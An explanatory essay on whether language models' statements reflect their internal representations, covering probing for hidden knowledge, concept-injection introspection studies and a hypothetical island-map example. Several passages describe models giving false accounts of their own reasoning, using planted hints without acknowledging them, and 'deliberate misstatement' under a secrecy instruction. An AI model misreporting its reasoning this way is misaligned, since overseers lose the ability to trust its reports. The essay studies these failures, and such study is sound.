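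Size can also strengthen one mechanism while weakening another. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured how much including a distracting word in the prompt raised the model's score for that word as a continuation. As Pythia models grew from 410 million to 12 billion weights, this effect fell from 4.85 to 2.06 when the surrounding text was a meaningful but false statement, but rose from 1.68 to 2.78 when the text was random. The paper attributes this to two mechanisms that change differently with size, though the scores alone don't show what those mechanisms are.

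## Whether what the model says comes from what it represents

The model with both a map and road rules placed C correctly on its map but usually gave the wrong distance to it. A model can also give the right distance when its map is wrong. A statement can therefore be true or false whether the model's representation is valid or invalid, which gives four possible combinations.

| | Valid map, with C at (3,4) | Invalid map, with C at (3,5) |
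|---|---|---|
| Right answer: C is 5 km from A | The model computes 5 km from its map | The model repeats a memorised sentence |
| Wrong answer | The road rules outweigh the map, and the model answers 7 km | The model computes 5.8 km from its map |

The map in the lower left cell is still valid for directions, even though it loses to the road rules on this distance. The upper left cell can also hide a mismatch, because a model with a perfect map may still take "5 km" from a memorised sentence. A wrong map sometimes gives a right answer by luck. If the model places C at (4,3), C is exactly 5 km from A but about 3.2 km from B, instead of 4 km.

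The tester can check whether an answer is right by measuring the island, but this doesn't show where the answer came from. Related questions help her distinguish a valid map from an invalid one, especially questions about a place that no text has mentioned, such as a campsite 1 km west of C. The campsite is about 4.5 km from A, but the wrong map puts it 5.4 km away. A good probe can read C's position directly from the model's internal state.

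To find out which source produced an answer, she has to intervene. Suppose she moves C to (0,4) on the model's map. If the model computes the distance from the map, it will now answer 4 km. If it still answers 5 km, it is probably repeating a sentence, and if it still answers 7 km, it is probably adding up roads.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

There is good evidence that models give wrong answers while holding correct information, at least about isolated facts. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was correct. The probes worked best on activations at the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe there scored a correct answer from Mistral-7b-instruct above a wrong one 85% of the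 time, compared with 71% for a probe at the last token. Methods that used only the model's outputs reached 75% at best.

The researchers then had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose one of the 30 answers. This made little difference when the model was usually right. But in some cases it raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points when the model mostly gave one wrong answer and only occasionally the right one, or gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often.

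A probe that recognises wrong answers may be detecting only the model's uncertainty, which doesn't show that the model holds the right answer. Probes trained on one kind of task also rarely did better than a measure based on output probabilities when tested on another kind, unless the two tasks needed similar skills. The probes were therefore not detecting a single signal of truth shared across all tasks.

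Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a stricter test, which compares answers to the same question. Let $S(q,a)$ be any score for answer $a$ to question $q$ that someone can compute from the model. The model's knowledge of the answer, relative to that score, is

$$K(q) = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{number of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer}}.$$

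An *external* score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an *internal* score can also use its activations. The model has *hidden knowledge* if some internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external score.

One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows how the candidate answers rated on three scores in Gemma 2 9B.

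| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, which counts as perfect knowledge by this measure, although the model would usually have written "BMW". But $K$ depends only on the order of the scores, and the probe gave even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct.

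The full study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each model and had another language model mark them. If the reference answer wasn't among them, the researchers added it. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

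The probe gave a higher average $K$ than any external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, which is the gap between an external $K$ of 0.5 and an internal $K$ of 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama was better at judging answers than at producing them.

On 7.2% of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. However, the probe may have responded partly to who wrote the answers, because the reference answer was the only candidate the model hadn't written itself. Adding wrong answers that the model didn't write would test this.

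The three models are small and old, but in Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 also failed to recall many facts they had stored.

Hidden knowledge in this sense falls short of a valid representation, because the model evidently doesn't rely on it enough when it writes. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check related facts. A model that ranks "Paris" first as the capital of France might not rank "France" first as the country Paris is in.

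### Knowledge that the model has to be led to

Models can also fail to apply what they know to a larger task. In *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*, Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) asked models whether two patents with very similar descriptions were for the same invention. The patent office had granted each patent separately, so the right answer was always no. Llama 3.1 8B answered yes for about 70% of 5,000 pairs.

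The researchers then had the model write six questions about each patent, such as what a component does, and answer them without outside help. When given these answers, the model made many fewer mistakes. Answers based on scientific papers reduced the errors further, but by less than the model's own answers had. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model made most of the errors because it didn't use knowledge it had.

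That may be right, but the design makes it hard to be sure. Some models strongly preferred one word. Mistral 7B, for example, tended to answer yes both when asked whether two patents were the same and when asked whether they were different. Since the two patents in every pair were different, anything that made Llama more likely to answer no, including a longer prompt with more details on which the patents could differ, would have looked like better use of its knowledge. Running the same comparison on pairs that describe one invention in different words would show whether the extra answers help the model distinguish descriptions of the same invention from descriptions of different ones.

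### A sum and its explanation

People also ask models how they arrived at an answer, and the reply can be wrong even when the answer is right. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates that the sum is near 92, while a parallel path uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

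When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in school: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same parallel paths, so the model hadn't used the carrying method here either.

An intervention also provides evidence that the final-digit path helps produce the model's answers. The same path was active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of a journal, which can be found by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

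The tracing method uses a simplified substitute for the network, and it gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It may have missed mechanisms that contribute to the sum. Still, the paths it found are quite different from the procedure the model described.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model's explanation of how it adds differs from its actual calculation because it learned them differently. It learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, but it developed its method of calculating them as training adjusted its weights to improve predictions. The explanation justifies the answer and matches part of the process, since the model does combine the final digits, but it is mostly false as a report of what happened inside the network.

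A model that gives the distance from A to C as 5 km might say that it used Pythagoras's theorem, whether it computed the distance from coordinates or found it in a table. The reasoning a model writes before answering can also be incomplete. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes tests in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

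### Planting a concept and asking about it

Some experiments suggest that models can nevertheless report a little about their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used concept injection. For example, he found a pattern for "bread" by recording a model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for many other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

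Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named it. Otherwise, the model could have noticed that it was writing about bread and inferred the injection from that. In 100 trials where Lindsey injected nothing, the model never reported an injection, so the false alarm rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. Injecting concepts also didn't make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

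The model still failed in most trials. In one trial with the concept "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey did not explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the injected concept.

Two later studies repeated the experiment on models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined Gemma 3 27B both as released and after removing a direction in its activations that leads it to refuse requests.

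| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not given separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layers | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The models reported an injection much more often than they correctly named the concept, which suggests that they often detect a disturbance without identifying it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. If it had been reading the injected pattern imperfectly, its mistakes should have resembled the concepts that Lederman and Mahowald injected, but they were common, concrete words.

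Some of the reports were a side effect of the injection. At one setting, 29% of the time, injecting a concept led Qwen to say that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as one into itself. Lederman and Mahowald found other layers where Qwen clearly reported injections into itself more often, and they base their case for introspection on those layers.

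In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that even a model that passes these controls may be detecting only that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had distinguished injections from ordinary trials well, but they often classified these prompts as injections. When the researchers added a third option for manipulation through the text, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

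Singh and colleagues found a more basic problem in another kind of experiment, where a model predicts labels that researchers derived from its activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well as the models or better. A model can therefore succeed at such a task by reading the text, without access to its internal state.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this criticism doesn't show that models can't introspect. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text fixed while changing the activations, and concluded that the model processes information about its internal state before it answers. But all these experiments concern an artificial disturbance. A model could reliably notice one and still be unable to report whether it represents C at (3,4) or (3,5).

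### Failed retrieval, imitation and deliberate misstatement

A model's statement can fail to match what it represents for several reasons, and someone who sees only the statement can't tell which one applies. In *failed retrieval*, the right information is in the network but doesn't determine the answer, as with the Volvo bus. It often helps to ask for the same fact in a different way, such as with a multiple-choice question, or to give the model time to reason.

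*Imitation* explains why a model's account of its addition describes carrying the one. The model writes what people usually write in that situation, which may or may not match what the network did. Easier questions won't help, because the problem isn't a failure to retrieve information. The tester has to change the mechanism and see whether the explanation changes. If she deletes the model's map so that it answers from a table, and its explanation still describes using coordinates, the explanation doesn't depend on the map.

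In *deliberate misstatement*, the model uses the correct information to select a false statement. The term describes how the model produces the answer and doesn't require it to have feelings or a guilty conscience. Suppose the model has an instruction to keep C's location secret and follows it by adding 2 km to every distance from C. It answers that C is 7 km from A, just like a model that uses the road rules. If the tester then moves C to (0,4) on the map, the road rules still give 7 km, but the model with the instruction answers 6 km because it adds 2 km to the new true distance of 4 km. Removing the instruction should also bring back the correct answer.

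Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, mention that models have claimed ignorance of sensitive facts. Such a denial may be deliberate, but training can also produce a habit of denial. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* attributes Gemma's low rate of reports partly to training that teaches models to deny having thoughts, which would explain why removing the refusal direction raised the rate so much. Lederman and Mahowald found that when their models denied an injection, the middle layers had often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in trials without one. Later layers then reversed this. The information was present, but a habit of answering "no" to such questions would be enough to suppress it.

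### What a claim to understand is worth

A model's statement that it understands the island is weak evidence because the model might well make the same statement if it didn't. Its training text is full of people describing what they know and how they think, so it can produce a convincing description without examining anything. The value of the claim depends on how much more often the model makes it when it is true:

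$$\frac{P(\text{understands} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{doesn't} \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{P(\text{understands})}{P(\text{doesn't})} \times \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{understands})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{doesn't})}.$$

Suppose a model claims to understand 95% of the islands that it does understand and 90% of those that it doesn't. If the tester initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model understood a particular island, its claim to understand that island would raise her estimate to just 51%. If the figures were 60% and 5%, the same claim would raise it to 92%. A model that often admits ignorance can therefore be much more informative than one that rarely does, provided that it does so mainly for islands it doesn't understand. To estimate these figures, the tester needs islands on which she has already tested the model in other ways.

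She should also ask the model for a more specific claim. "I understand the island" is hard to check, but "I have C 4 km north of B" can be checked against the model's other answers. If the model then gives distances that fit C at (3,5), its report about its own map was wrong, whatever the real island looks like.

Another check is whether an outsider could have made the same report. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that after writing a sentence, a model can correctly identify its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. But another model can infer the temperature equally well from the same sentence, so the correct report is not evidence of special access.

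Such comparisons have had mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes one in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour did. In another, models' judgements about matters such as whether a sentence is grammatical matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

The strongest evidence for a report would be that it has the same cause as the behaviour it describes. On the island, moving C on the model's map should change both the distances the model gives and where it says C is. Atkinson and colleagues looked for such a common cause in models that made choices for fictional characters. Each character's preferences were five random weights on features such as the noise and price of a washing machine. They trained Qwen3-32B only on the choices of 100 characters, without stating the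 weights. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighted each feature.

The model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices. After 1,000 training steps, the preferences inferred from its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but only 0.25 with the preferences it reported. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Some smaller models learned to choose well but ended up reporting preferences that tended to be the opposite of those inferred from their choices.

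Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of models. In each pair, one model reported a character's preferences accurately and the other reported them inaccurately. They measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means the two tasks relied on the same parts in the same proportions, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. When only the parts that mattered most for one task were switched on, restoring the other task took 8 to 12 times fewer parts in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones.

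This test doesn't require anyone to check, or even understand, what the model reports. But so far it separates groups better than individuals, because many accurate reporters scored as low as the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that some of these low-scoring accurate reporters may be "correct confabulators", which report their preferences accurately through a process unrelated to how they choose.
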